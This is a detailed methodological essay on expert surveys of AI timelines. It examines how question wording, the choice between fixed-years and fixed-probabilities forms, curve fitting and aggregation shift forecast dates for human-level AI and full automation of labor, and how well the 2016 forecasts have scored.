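Adamczewski changed the published method in four ways. He rated each change for its impact and for his confidence that it is an improvement.

| Change | Impact | His confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of individual forecasts | High | Very high |
| Pool the HLMI and FAOL answers | High | Moderate |
| Combine people's curves by the median, not the mean | High | Very low |
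| Use curves that pass through all three of a person's answers | Minimal | High |

The first change affects only the chart. He replaces the bootstrap band, which reflects chance variation in who answered, with a band showing the middle half of the individual forecasts. That band runs from a 1% to a 60% chance for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. He didn't shade more because a band holding 95% of the forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

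The other three changes can move the dates, and he is least sure of the two that move them most. Readers can compare his results with the ones he gets using the survey authors' method.

| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, survey authors' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, survey authors' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

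(His 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the published 2116. He doesn't explain the difference, which is small for an event that far away.)

More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two milestones equal weight. That seems fair, though the data don't require it. As a rough estimate using the constant-chance curves from earlier sections, the average of the two curves reaches 50% in about 2067 with equal weights, but in about 2057 if every answer counts once, which gives HLMI 69% of the weight. A pooled date therefore depends partly on how many people the survey team assigned to each question, or on a decision to ignore those numbers.

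The pooled curve also reaches 80% before either of the curves above it, although it uses the same answers, because it takes their median instead of their mean. Suppose 25 of 100 respondents think full automation will never be feasible and the other 75 are certain of it by 2100. The mean probability then never rises above 75%, while the median is 100% by 2100. The real FAOL answers are fairly close to this example. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one big cluster of forecasts near 0% and another near 100%, which is why the mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

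At the early end, the median has the opposite effect. The fixed-years group gave FAOL a mean chance of 12% within 20 years but a median of 2%, because a minority gave high probabilities. Taking the median therefore narrows the forecast at both ends. Adamczewski's range is 55 years wide, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone under the older method. The forecast looks more certain, even though adding a second milestone with much later dates should have made it less certain.

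He chose the median because it gives the same result whether one combines people's probabilities for each year or their years for each probability, but he doesn't claim that it is right. Some alternatives don't work at all. For example, the mean number of years until FAOL is 50% likely is about 784,000, presumably because a few people wrote "never" and the team coded that as 100 million years.

Another candidate is the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, a tenfold drop, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean 0%, a single 100% makes it 100%, and the survey has many of both.

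Adamczewski tried capping the extreme answers to avoid the problem. He found that the ordinary average behaves roughly like the geometric version with probabilities below 10% raised to 10% and those above 90% lowered to 90%. He thinks this capping discards a lot of information, since the survey asks half its respondents for the years by which they see a 10% and a 90% chance of human-level AI.

### How much the fitted curves matter

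Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve can't match all three of a person's answers, the published fitting method tends to match two closely and ignore the third. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted curve put the odds at about 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

Yet replacing the gamma curves with Adamczewski's own, which pass through every answer, hardly changes the combined forecast. Using other standard families of curves, or measuring the gaps between the curves and the answers differently, also makes little difference. This supports the published dates, though Adamczewski admits it is a little surprising.

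The choice of curve can greatly change one person's date. For example, a respondent might give full automation of labor (FAOL) a 3% chance within 20 years and a 10% chance within 40. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 75 fits both answers, but so does a lognormal curve, which assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve.

| Curve through 3% at 20 years and 10% at 40 | Years until 50% | Years until 80% |
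|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 126 | 225 |
| Lognormal | 176 | 466 |

Suppose a colleague with the same beliefs about the next 40 years gets the fixed-probabilities form. She writes 40 years for 10% and 100 years for 50%. The analyst will find a gap of 26 years between the two researchers if he uses the first curve and 76 years if he uses the second. The researchers agree about the only date they both addressed, so the size of the gap comes from the analyst's choice of curve.

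Curve fitting doesn't much distort the colleague's 50% date, because she gave that date directly. Adamczewski found that even in the worst gamma fits, the badly missed answer was the one at 10% or 90%, never the one at 50%. But people in the fixed-years group supply a 50% date only if their probabilities happen to pass 50% within the years on the form.

For HLMI, the fixed-years group's mean probability in 2023 rose from 35% within 20 years to 55% within 40. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% after about 35 years, close to the published figure of 34 from the fitted curves.

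For full automation of labor (FAOL), the mean answer was a 25% chance at 50 years, the last year on the form. Extending the trend linearly puts the 50% date about 112 years away, and assuming a constant chance per year puts it at 122. At least half of the group, and possibly as many as 85%, gave less than 50% for that last year, so most of the group's individual 50% dates come only from extending the fitted curves. At least 15% gave FAOL no chance within 50 years, and a curve that starts to rise after 60 years fits their answers as well as one that starts to rise after 6,000.

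Averaging probabilities instead of dates probably keeps the choice of curve from badly distorting the FAOL forecast. At 93 years, the wait behind the published date of 2116, the imaginary respondent's gamma curve gives 35% and her lognormal curve gives 29%. Switching curves moves her own 50% date by 50 years but her contribution to the average by only six points. If everybody in the fixed-years half were like her and the other half didn't change, the pooled average would move by three points and the FAOL date by about eight years, which is noticeable but small next to the 69-year gap.

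The raw answers, without curves fitted to them, are enough to show whether the gaps exist. Adamczewski publishes their medians for 2023, when the groups of respondents were far larger than in 2016.

| Milestone | Fixed years: median probability | Fixed probabilities: median years until 10%, 50% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10%, 30% and 50% within 10, 20 and 40 years | 5, 20 and 50 |
| FAOL | 0%, 2% and 10% within 10, 20 and 50 years | 40, 70 and 100 |

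The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years on one form and within 40 years on the other. The fitted curves give 17 and 34 years, which is also a twofold difference, so the fitting didn't enlarge this gap.

His figures for retail salespeople can also be compared as shares, without using medians or curves. In the fixed-probabilities group, at least 85% gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance. In the other group, between 50% and 75% gave at least a 50% chance by 2043. The two shares would be equal if respondents were coherent, but they differ by at least ten percentage points, however one counts the people who answered exactly 50%.

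The gap between tasks and occupations is just as visible. It is 50 years in the fixed-probabilities medians, which required no extrapolation. In the fixed-years half, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Extrapolation probably explains some of the difference between the 50-year gap and the published 69-year gap, though the published figure is also based on means rather than medians.

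### Changes over time under constant wording

The surveys may still show correctly how forecasts change over time. If a question's wording multiplies the wait that people report by a constant factor, the percentage changes in those waits are right even though the waits themselves are wrong. Similarly, a kitchen scale that reads 20% too high still shows correctly that a loaf has lost a tenth of its weight. AI Impacts has used almost identical questions in every wave.

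The waves since 2022 fit this idea well. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait for a 50% chance fell by 37% for HLMI and 35% for FAOL. Between 2023 and 2024, it fell by 25% and 20%. The waits given for the two questions differ by a factor of about four, but they fell by nearly the same proportion each time. According to Portfolio, the 2024 wave took place in December of that year, so about fourteen months separated the surveys in both cases.

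Respondents who keep giving the same comfortable number of years can't produce such a trend. Someone who said "30 years" in both 2022 and 2023 would have moved her date a year later. The group's dates moved earlier, so many people must have answered differently.

The raw medians extend the comparison back to 2016 and cover both forms of the question. In 2016, the median fixed-years respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and a 30% chance within 40. In 2023, the median fixed-years respondent gave the same probabilities for 10 and 20 years. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 40 years to 20. The two groups disagreed about the date in both surveys, but both halved their estimates of the wait. This is perhaps the best single piece of evidence for trusting the trend, because it doesn't depend on fitting curves or pooling answers.

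The constant factor fits FAOL less well over the longer period. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median wait for a 50% chance of FAOL fell by only 30%, from the 100 years that Grace and colleagues report for 2016 to 70 years in 2023. The pooled FAOL date moved later between 2016 and 2022, though perhaps only by chance. The constant factor therefore describes only the last three waves. Someone relying on the trend can be fairly confident that researchers' dates have moved earlier, but less confident about how much.

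The 2024 changes are unlikely to be due to chance. If the HLMI and FAOL groups made up the same shares of the sample as in 2023, and individual answers varied as much as assumed earlier, the margin of error is less than two years for the five-year change in the HLMI date and about ten years for the 18-year change in the FAOL date.

A change in who answered is harder to rule out. The widening from two venues to six in 2023 seems harmless, since respondents from the original two held similar opinions to the rest. The mix of countries could also have changed, and in 2023 people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than others. But their share of the sample would have had to rise by about 45 percentage points in a single wave to move the HLMI date by five years. Even a rise from 0% to 100% would have moved the date by only 11 years, less than the 13-year move of the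 year before.

In 2024 the team also removed people it had invited by mistake, who made up 23% of those who replied. Suppose the 2023 results included the same share of such people. Removing them would explain the five-year change only if they expected HLMI about 22 years later than everyone else. That would be a large difference, but nobody has published these people's answers.

The shortage of researchers from leading AI companies probably shifts the survey's dates in the other direction. Portfolio cites a separate group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose median expert expects much less progress than the heads of those companies do. If the companies' staff share their bosses' views, their growing absence should have made the survey's dates later.

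The drop in the response rate from 15% to 10% could also have moved the dates earlier, if skeptical researchers had become less willing to take part. A few people do stay away because of their opinions. The 2024 invitation included a link where people could explain why they didn't want to answer. Only 12 used it, and two of them listed among their reasons that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expect from such research. We can learn almost nothing from twelve comments about the roughly 18,000 people who didn't reply. Still, to match the results, a loss of skeptics would have to affect both milestones about equally. It would also have to add to the larger shift in 2023, for which the team did compare respondents with non-respondents.

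The trend measures a change in researchers' opinions rather than AI progress. Researchers may have overreacted to ChatGPT, or may still be catching up with what they should have concluded years earlier.

### Whether an average has to be anyone's belief

Adamczewski says in a footnote that, because the answers depend so heavily on wording, purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" and say that his chart doesn't show a range of opinion at all. In the FAOL forecasts, for example, if half of the respondents put the chance by some year near 0% and the other half put it near 100%, the average is about 50%, which hardly anybody believes.

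In his suggested summary, Adamczewski describes "substantial disagreement among experts". Differences between the questions explain some of the spread in his pooled sample, but probably not most of it, because answers varied widely even among people who got the same question. Among those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%.

His main reply is that science always combines things that are alike in some ways and different in others. He adds that anyone who rejects pooling on principle must also reject the published dates, because those have always come from merging the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. This is a fair point against people who quote 2047 and dismiss 2073, but not against anyone willing to give up both numbers and look at four separate curves.

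A better reply is that a forecast can be useful even if no one believes it. A respondent at the low end of that middle 70% gives HLMI a 4% chance within 20 years, and one at the high end gives it 75%. Their average is 39.5%. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

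| Outcome | Score for 4% | Score for 75% | Mean of the two scores | Score for 39.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 20 years | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| No HLMI within 20 years | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

When forecasters give different probabilities, arithmetic guarantees that their average forecast will score better than their individual forecasts do on average, whatever the outcome. Grace makes a related point in the FAQ. She says that experts who disagree this much must individually be fairly inaccurate on average, but that their disagreement doesn't show whether their combined judgment is good.

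The same arithmetic supports merging the answers to the two forms of the question, as long as nobody knows which form is more accurate. The merged forecast can't score worse than the average of the two separate forecasts' scores, though it can easily score worse than the better one. Merging also doesn't correct errors that everybody shares. The guarantee holds for the ordinary average of probabilities, which the survey uses, but not for Adamczewski's median.

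Merging HLMI with FAOL is a bigger step, because the scores in the table make sense only if both people are forecasting the same event. Adamczewski thinks it is legitimate to treat the two questions as different wordings of one. If he is right, 2073 is a sensible compromise between two imperfect measurements. But if jobs involve more than tasks, 2073 is not a forecast of either event, and the calculation is no reason to prefer it to two separate dates.

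### Which date people quote

Most people quote the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint on the 2023 wave. Seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave both. The count is tiny, but if the six had each chosen a date by tossing a coin, the chance of all of them choosing HLMI would have been 1 in 64. One of the six is about real interest rates, where it matters a good deal whether the date is 2047 or 2116.

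News reports follow a similar pattern. VentureBeat's headline on the 2023 wave is about AI beating humans at all tasks in 20 years, and the article mentions occupations only further down. Portfolio follows the HLMI date through all four waves, then cites the FAOL date as a sign that the result depends on the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review written for decision-makers, gives both dates in its summary but treats 2047 as the survey's median and the FAOL date as an additional estimate.

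There are good reasons to prefer the HLMI number as a record of what people answered. HLMI is the survey's main milestone, more people answered the question, and its 50% date lies within the years that the form asks about, so it depends much less on the tail of a curve. These reasons don't make 2047 a better forecast of when machines will be able to do everybody's job, though many readers will understand it that way.

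In 2022, AI Impacts announced only an HLMI date. Its 2023 summary began with the change since the previous survey, reporting that the dates had moved one to five decades earlier depending on the question, and noted that the two milestones got very different answers. The title of the 2024 results ends with "sooner than we thought". Leading with the trend makes sense because the trend depends less on wording than any single date does.

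Adamczewski prefers one headline result that covers both milestones. He expects a single number to spread whatever the authors do, and thinks that offering two mainly lets readers pick the one that suits them. He wants any summary to give at least two points on the curve instead of a median year. The usual reports give machines an even chance of doing all human work by 2047, while his combined result gives them a one-in-five chance by 2048.

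But in his short summaries he writes "tasks or occupations" as if the choice of word made no difference, so a reader who sees only those won't learn that it moved the date by 69 years. A short summary has room for this information, since Grace and colleagues included both milestones, with a date for each, in the abstract of their journal paper.

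## Whether changing the definition moves the date in other surveys

If the late dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) come from its definition, other surveys that define the milestone by jobs or set a stricter standard should also get later dates. Three features of the FAOL questions could make the dates later: they use the word "occupation", they require machines to master every occupation, and they follow questions about single jobs. Surveys outside ESPAI have combined these features differently.

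Two of the surveys asked about professions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) used the same definition to survey researchers in AI and robotics. Two others asked about tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning authors in 2019. The newest dates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers.

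| Survey | What machines must do | Respondents | Question form | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most human professions, as well as a typical human | 170 in four groups | Fixed probabilities | 2040 (2040 to 2050 by group) |
| Walsh, 2017 | The same | 200 in AI, 101 in robotics | Fixed probabilities, with a list of years | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 50%, 90% or 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 164 | Fixed probabilities | 2028, 2043 or 2068 |
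| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 289 | Both forms | 2060 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than the 90th-percentile professional | Expert panel | Year of arrival, if before 2100 | 2050 |

### Most professions instead of every task

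Müller and Bostrom's milestone is much easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) because the machine only has to match a typical human in most professions. They later thought they should perhaps have explained whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most working people have. A machine that could drive, sell and clean would replace many workers but cover only a few professions.

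Their overall date of 2040 depends heavily on who answered. People from two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a field that aims directly at human-level machines, gave 72 of the 170 answers, and their median was 2040. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. One of those groups was 29 people from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors.

Walsh suspected that AGI researchers tended to expect early dates, so he put the same question to authors from two general AI conferences and to robotics experts. Their medians were 2061 and 2065. Walsh interpolated these dates because respondents chose from a list of years that jumped from 2050 to 2075. The answers show only that fewer than half of each group chose 2050 or sooner and at least half chose 2075 or sooner.

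In the 2016 ESPAI wave, people given the fixed-probabilities form put a 50% chance of HLMI about 40 years away. About eight months later, the AI researchers in Walsh's survey put machines that could do most professions 44 years away. HLMI is the stricter milestone, yet ESPAI respondents expected it slightly sooner. The two surveys recruited from different conferences, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that researchers who published at Walsh's two conferences and other venues held similar opinions to those from ESPAI's original venues.

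The 2016 team expected the definition to matter. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), they tightened it partly because they feared that people had read the older one as a fairly low standard. The change made it less surprising to them that their dates were later than the 2035 to 2050 of earlier surveys. Walsh's result makes that explanation doubtful, since the older definition also gave a date around 2061 when he asked general AI researchers. The change in who answered is a more likely explanation.

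His survey is also evidence against the word "occupation" being the cause of the late FAOL dates. He used "profession", which means nearly the same thing and, if anything, brings harder jobs to mind. But his AI researchers gave 44 years, less than half the 90-year median for FAOL in 2016 among people who were asked in the same question form.

### Ninety percent of tasks, ninety-nine percent, and every task

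Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much "all" matters, because they asked the same people when AI could do several different shares of human work. Respondents had to consider all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. For each share of those tasks, they gave the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI systems could collectively do it.

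| Share of paid tasks | Share left for people | Median years until 50% likely | People who answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 25 | 6 |
| 99% | 1% | 50 | 15 |

For a collection of specialized systems, raising the requirement from 90% to 99% of tasks doubled the median wait from 25 to 50 years and more than doubled the number of people who thought the milestone impossible. The team counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the medians. Requiring one broadly capable system instead had a smaller effect, raising the median to 32.5 years for 90% of tasks and leaving it unchanged for 99%.

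Each tenfold cut in the work left for people seems to take a long time. If the next cuts also added 25 years each, machines would reach 99.9% of tasks after 75 years and 99.99% after 100. This is extrapolation from two points, and nobody in the survey gave a date for either share. But it shows how someone who takes "all" literally could expect a wait as long as the one for FAOL, without thinking that jobs contain anything besides tasks.

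The ESPAI respondents who dated HLMI don't seem to have taken "every task" so literally. Their median wait in 2016 was 40 years, shorter than the 50 years that Gruetzemacher's respondents gave for 99% of tasks two years later, even though HLMI includes the last 1% and requires machines to be better and cheaper than people. Differences between the samples make this more puzzling, because Gruetzemacher's survey included 45 people from a conference on human-level AI, who expected everything sooner. Without them, the date for 99% would have been even later.

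The order of the questions probably contributed to Gruetzemacher's result. Everyone gave a date for 50% of tasks first, then 90%, then 99%. A person who has just written "25 years" for one share of tasks can see that a larger share should take longer, and may add a round number of years without much thought. Someone asked only about "every task" has no smaller share to compare it with.

A 2009 survey also asked the same people to date several milestones. Müller and Bostrom report that its 21 participants gave a 50% chance of a machine passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing a Turing test (holding a conversation like a person) by 2040, and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. People who date several milestones in one sitting put them in a sensible order, but separate groups, each given only one definition, might not produce the same spacing.

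### A looser definition with almost no effect

Zhang and colleagues tried nearly that experiment. For people new to the survey, they replaced "every task" with more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and dropped the requirement that machines be cheaper than people. They defined these tasks as those in O*NET, a widely used database of the tasks current occupations require. This definition made it hard to take "task" to mean a tidy machine learning problem.

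The new definition, more than 90% of tasks instead of every task, gave 2060. To compare this with the 2016 answers about HLMI, the team recalculated the 2016 date with its own method, which takes the median of people's fitted curve parameters instead of the mean of their probabilities, and got 2058. Counted from each survey, the wait was 42 years for every task and 41 years for more than 90% of tasks. The two curves also give similar dates for a 10% chance (2032 and 2034) and a 90% chance (2106 and 2107). The team's tests found no significant difference between the curves (p = 0.60 and 0.65).

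Raising the share from 90% to 99% doubled the predicted wait among Gruetzemacher's respondents, who saw both shares, but raising it from over 90% to 100% made no visible difference when separate groups were asked about each.

If researchers came to expect human-level AI later between 2016 and 2019, that change could be hiding the effect of an easier definition, which might have brought the date back to where it started. The 49 people who had also answered in 2016 provide a check, because Zhang and colleagues gave them the original HLMI definition again. This group's date moved from 2062 to 2076.

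In 2019, the returning respondents' date for "every task" was 16 years later than the new respondents' date for "over 90%". But in 2016 the returning respondents had already given a date four years later than the full sample's. If the definition caused the other 12 years, the wait for every task would be roughly 30% longer than the wait for over 90%, far from double. Even 30% may be too high, because the shift from 2062 to 2076 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10), and 49 people are too few to distinguish a modest effect of the definition from chance.

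The new respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of the 18 narrow milestones that both surveys included, so these results don't suggest growing pessimism either. The change in the years offered to respondents may explain some of the difference.

### Similar definitions, seventeen years apart

Comparisons between surveys are much less reliable than comparisons within one. For example, the two task-counting surveys took place little more than a year apart and used nearly the same milestone, 90% in Gruetzemacher's and over 90% in Zhang's. Both count paid work, let different systems handle different tasks, and use an ordinary worker as the standard. But the date was 2043 in Gruetzemacher's survey and 2060 in Zhang's.

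Question form probably explains much of the difference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only fixed probabilities, while the 2060 date combines answers to both forms. In Zhang's survey, the half of respondents given fixed probabilities gave waits about 43% shorter than the other half. If the pooled wait of 41 years is the geometric mean of the two halves' waits, the fixed-probabilities half alone would have given about 31 years.

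Much of the remaining difference comes from who was surveyed. In a regression by Gruetzemacher and colleagues that adjusts for job, region and gender, people from the human-level AI conference predicted waits for the 90% milestone about half as long as other respondents' (the coefficient was −0.676 on a log scale, and e^(−0.676) ≈ 0.51). They made up 27% of the sample. Without them, the typical predicted wait would rise from 25 years to about 30.

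After these adjustments, two similar definitions that seemed to give waits of 25 and 41 years give waits of about 30 and 31. This arithmetic is too rough to justify so close a match, because it treats medians and averages of logarithms as interchangeable. Still, a reader who compared only the published dates could mistake the 17-year gap between them for an effect of wording.

The choice of conference halved the predicted wait, about as much as changing the definition from 99% to 90% of tasks. So a gap of ten or twenty years between two surveys is weak evidence that their definitions caused it. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger and appears between randomly assigned groups from the same sample, so these confounders can't explain it. They mainly make small effects hard to detect in the other surveys.

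### The 2026 panel and the effect of a condition

Of the definitions used outside ESPAI, the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is the closest to FAOL, because it requires machines to succeed in every occupation in a very broad class. The system must be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labor.

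Parts of this definition are harder to meet than FAOL. The system has to be on sale and beat a very good professional. The forecast is also for the year when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system itself arrives. Other parts are easier, since machines can leave physical work and a tenth of each job to people.

The panel's median of 2050 isn't directly comparable with an ESPAI date, because it is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AGI arrives by then and, separately, the year it would arrive if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance, so someone who accepts that figure has to multiply each conditional probability by 0.8 to get the chance that AGI will have arrived by a given year.

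| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Chance without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An expert with these views therefore thinks AGI probably won't have arrived by 2050. Her unconditional 50% date is the year when 0.8 times the conditional probability equals 50%, so the conditional probability must reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the published probabilities for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057.

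The correction grows quickly as arrival becomes less certain. If an expert gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100, her unconditional probability reaches 50% only when her conditional curve reaches 83%. If she gives it a 40% chance, she has no 50% date this century, however early her conditional date is. The calculation is exact for one person, but the panel's medians may come from different people, so 2057 is only approximate for the group. The panel's superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, also gave an 80% chance, and their conditional median was 2047, so their unconditional date would be later than 2047.

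Leaving out "never" answers has the same effect, but a smaller one. Müller and Bostrom dropped seven people who ticked "never" for the 50% date, but they were only 4% of the sample, too few to change the median much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues dropped 9% for the 99% milestone. If those people were counted as later than everyone else, the median would be the year by which about 55% of the other respondents' 50% dates fall.

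The unconditional date of 2057 falls between the dates from ESPAI's 2024 wave, which were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. A definition that names every non-physical occupation can therefore produce a date about four decades earlier than FAOL's. Leaving out physical work probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since ESPAI respondents expected machines to wire a house sooner than they expected HLMI.

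Letting AI miss a tenth of the tasks in each job may matter more. If requiring 99% of tasks instead of 90% doubled the panel's wait of 31 years, as it did for Gruetzemacher's respondents, the panel's date would be around 2088. This is a guess, since the doubling comes from a different group of people and a different kind of milestone, but it suggests that the last tasks in each job could add several decades.

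### Which part of the FAOL questions fits the pattern

The word "occupation" is the weakest of the three explanations. Every survey that used "occupation" or "profession" without ESPAI's series of job questions got a median between 2039 and 2065, while the FAOL dates run from 2098 to 2164. The 2039 median came from Walsh's survey of 548 readers of a news website.

The requirement that AI do all work is a better explanation, but the wording alone doesn't seem to be enough. The definition of HLMI requires AI to do every task, yet respondents expected about the same wait for it as for AI that could do most professions or over 90% of tasks. The requirement made a large difference in Gruetzemacher's survey, where respondents had just given dates for smaller shares of work and could see how much the question required.

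ESPAI's job questions may similarly make FAOL respondents notice the demand. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (2016) shows their order, and AI Impacts gives the raw medians for each.

| Milestone, in the order of the questionnaire | Median years until 50% likely | Median probability within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 95% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 50% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 91.5% |
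| AI researcher | 50 | 10% |
| An occupation the respondent expects to be among the last | 100 | 3.5% |
| Full automation of labor | 90 | 3% |
| HLMI (separate respondents) | 40 | 30% (within 40 years) |

The median estimate rises most when respondents have to think of a job that will be among the last to be automated. It goes from 50 years for the job of AI researcher to 100 years for the job they chose, and the FAOL answers then stay close to 100 years in both forms of the question. Most respondents had in effect already estimated a date for FAOL before they read its definition.

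In the fixed-probabilities half, the date for AI researchers is only 10 years after the date for HLMI. The averaged curves for the same wave put the gap at at least 35 years, and the fixed-years half also gives much lower probabilities for AI researchers than for HLMI. The strangely late date for AI researchers therefore depends partly on the question form and on how the analyst combines the answers. The date for the last occupation, however, is late in both halves even without a fitted curve.

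The printout also makes it less likely that respondents switched to forecasting adoption when they reached full automation of labor (FAOL). The question about the last occupation includes the reminder "Remember to consider feasibility, not adoption", which appears in the same place in the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire. The median answer of 100 years came from respondents who had just read that reminder.

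Thinking about jobs in general doesn't have this effect. Before dating human-level AI, Walsh's respondents judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within the next two decades. The AI researchers among them still gave a wait only seven years longer than the 37 years given by the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, who saw the same definition without the list of jobs. But Walsh didn't ask anyone to identify or date the last job to be automated, and the milestone doesn't depend on that job because it covers only "most" professions.

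The preceding questions are therefore the best of the three explanations, though they probably affect the dates only because the definition requires all occupations to be automated, and the questions make respondents name the hardest one. Some of the 100 years may still be a reflex, because the phrase "among the final ones" readily prompts a large round number. No survey outside ESPAI has asked about every occupation, including physical work, without first asking about particular jobs, so no survey has measured the effect of the definition alone.

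## Which question form has come closer to events

If one question form gave more accurate forecasts, the survey team could drop the other, and the 2023 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would move from 2047 to either 2040 or 2057. In their paper on the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in the forecasting literature on which form is more accurate, and two waves later they still didn't know whether either was. The remaining option is to compare the answers with what has happened since.

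### Forecasts that have come due

Researchers answered the first wave in May and June 2016, so their ten-year forecasts ended in mid-2026. HLMI hadn't arrived by then, but this hardly shows which form was more accurate, because both had produced low estimates. The median fixed-years respondent had given HLMI a 1% chance within ten years, and the median fixed-probabilities respondent had put the 10% point 15 years away. The forecasts for the four single occupations don't show which form was more accurate either, because the median chance for truck driving within ten years was 50% under both forms, and the medians for the other three jobs differ by about five percentage points or less.

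The 32 narrow milestones, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, are more useful. By the medians AI Impacts lists, 28 milestones reach a 50% chance within ten years under fixed probabilities, compared with 16 under fixed years. Adding up the ten-year probabilities gives about 18 milestones expected by mid-2026 under fixed probabilities and about 13 under fixed years.

This comparison needs little curve fitting because, for 24 of the milestones, the median fixed-probabilities answer for a 10%, 50% or 90% chance is exactly ten years. For the other eight, the figures here are linear interpolations between the medians, capped at 90%.

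Deciding whether a milestone has been met is harder, because the survey asked what a top lab could build within a year, not what any lab had built. A lab may be able to do something it has never tried or has done only in private. Because of the one-year window, a public success as late as mid-2027 could show that a task was feasible in mid-2026.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average of the squared errors described earlier, taken over a whole list of forecasts, so lower is better.

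Suppose that labs have met 20 of the 32 milestones, and that one forecaster gave every milestone a 30% chance while another gave every milestone 50%. The first is off by 0.7 on the 20 that happened and by 0.3 on the 12 that didn't, so her score is

(20 × 0.7² + 12 × 0.3²) / 32 = 0.34.

The second forecaster is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25, which is better. But if the judge accepts that labs have met only 10 of the 32 milestones, the first forecaster's score improves to about 0.215 and beats the second's, which stays at 0.25.

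### Two gradings from 2023

The only full gradings found so far are more than three years old. Levermore (2023) judged in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* that 10 of the milestones had happened by February 2023, about as many as the respondents had expected. Alexander graded the same list for his essay that year and judged that 11 had happened.

| Status in early 2023 | Milestones |
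|---|---|
| Both accepted | Grouping images of unfamiliar objects; rendering a filmed scene from a new angle; transcribing speech; sorting long lists; writing simple Python code; answering factual questions of three kinds; explaining moves in a game; winning at poker |
| Only Alexander accepted | Writing a high school history essay |
| Neither accepted | The other 21, including translation, phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, folding laundry, a 5 km race on two legs, the Putnam mathematics competition, publishable theorems, hit songs and a bestseller |

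Even the top row is not fully reliable, because Alexander marks the filmed scene and speech transcription as met in his table for the 2016 forecasts but as unmet in his table for the 2022 forecasts. The bottom row describes early 2023, so it isn't a current list of what AI fails to do. No published grading of all 32 milestones at the ten-year mark has been found.

Levermore gave the respondents a Brier score of 0.21 and concluded that they had done fairly well. He had first published 0.19, then revised his judgments on two milestones, StarCraft and explaining moves in a game. The second revision accounts for nearly all of the difference. The respondents' answers implied a 10% chance that AI could explain its moves by then, so counting that milestone as met raised its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81, which added 0.025 to the average over all 32 milestones. A single debatable judgment can therefore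 change a score as much as a real difference between two forecasters.

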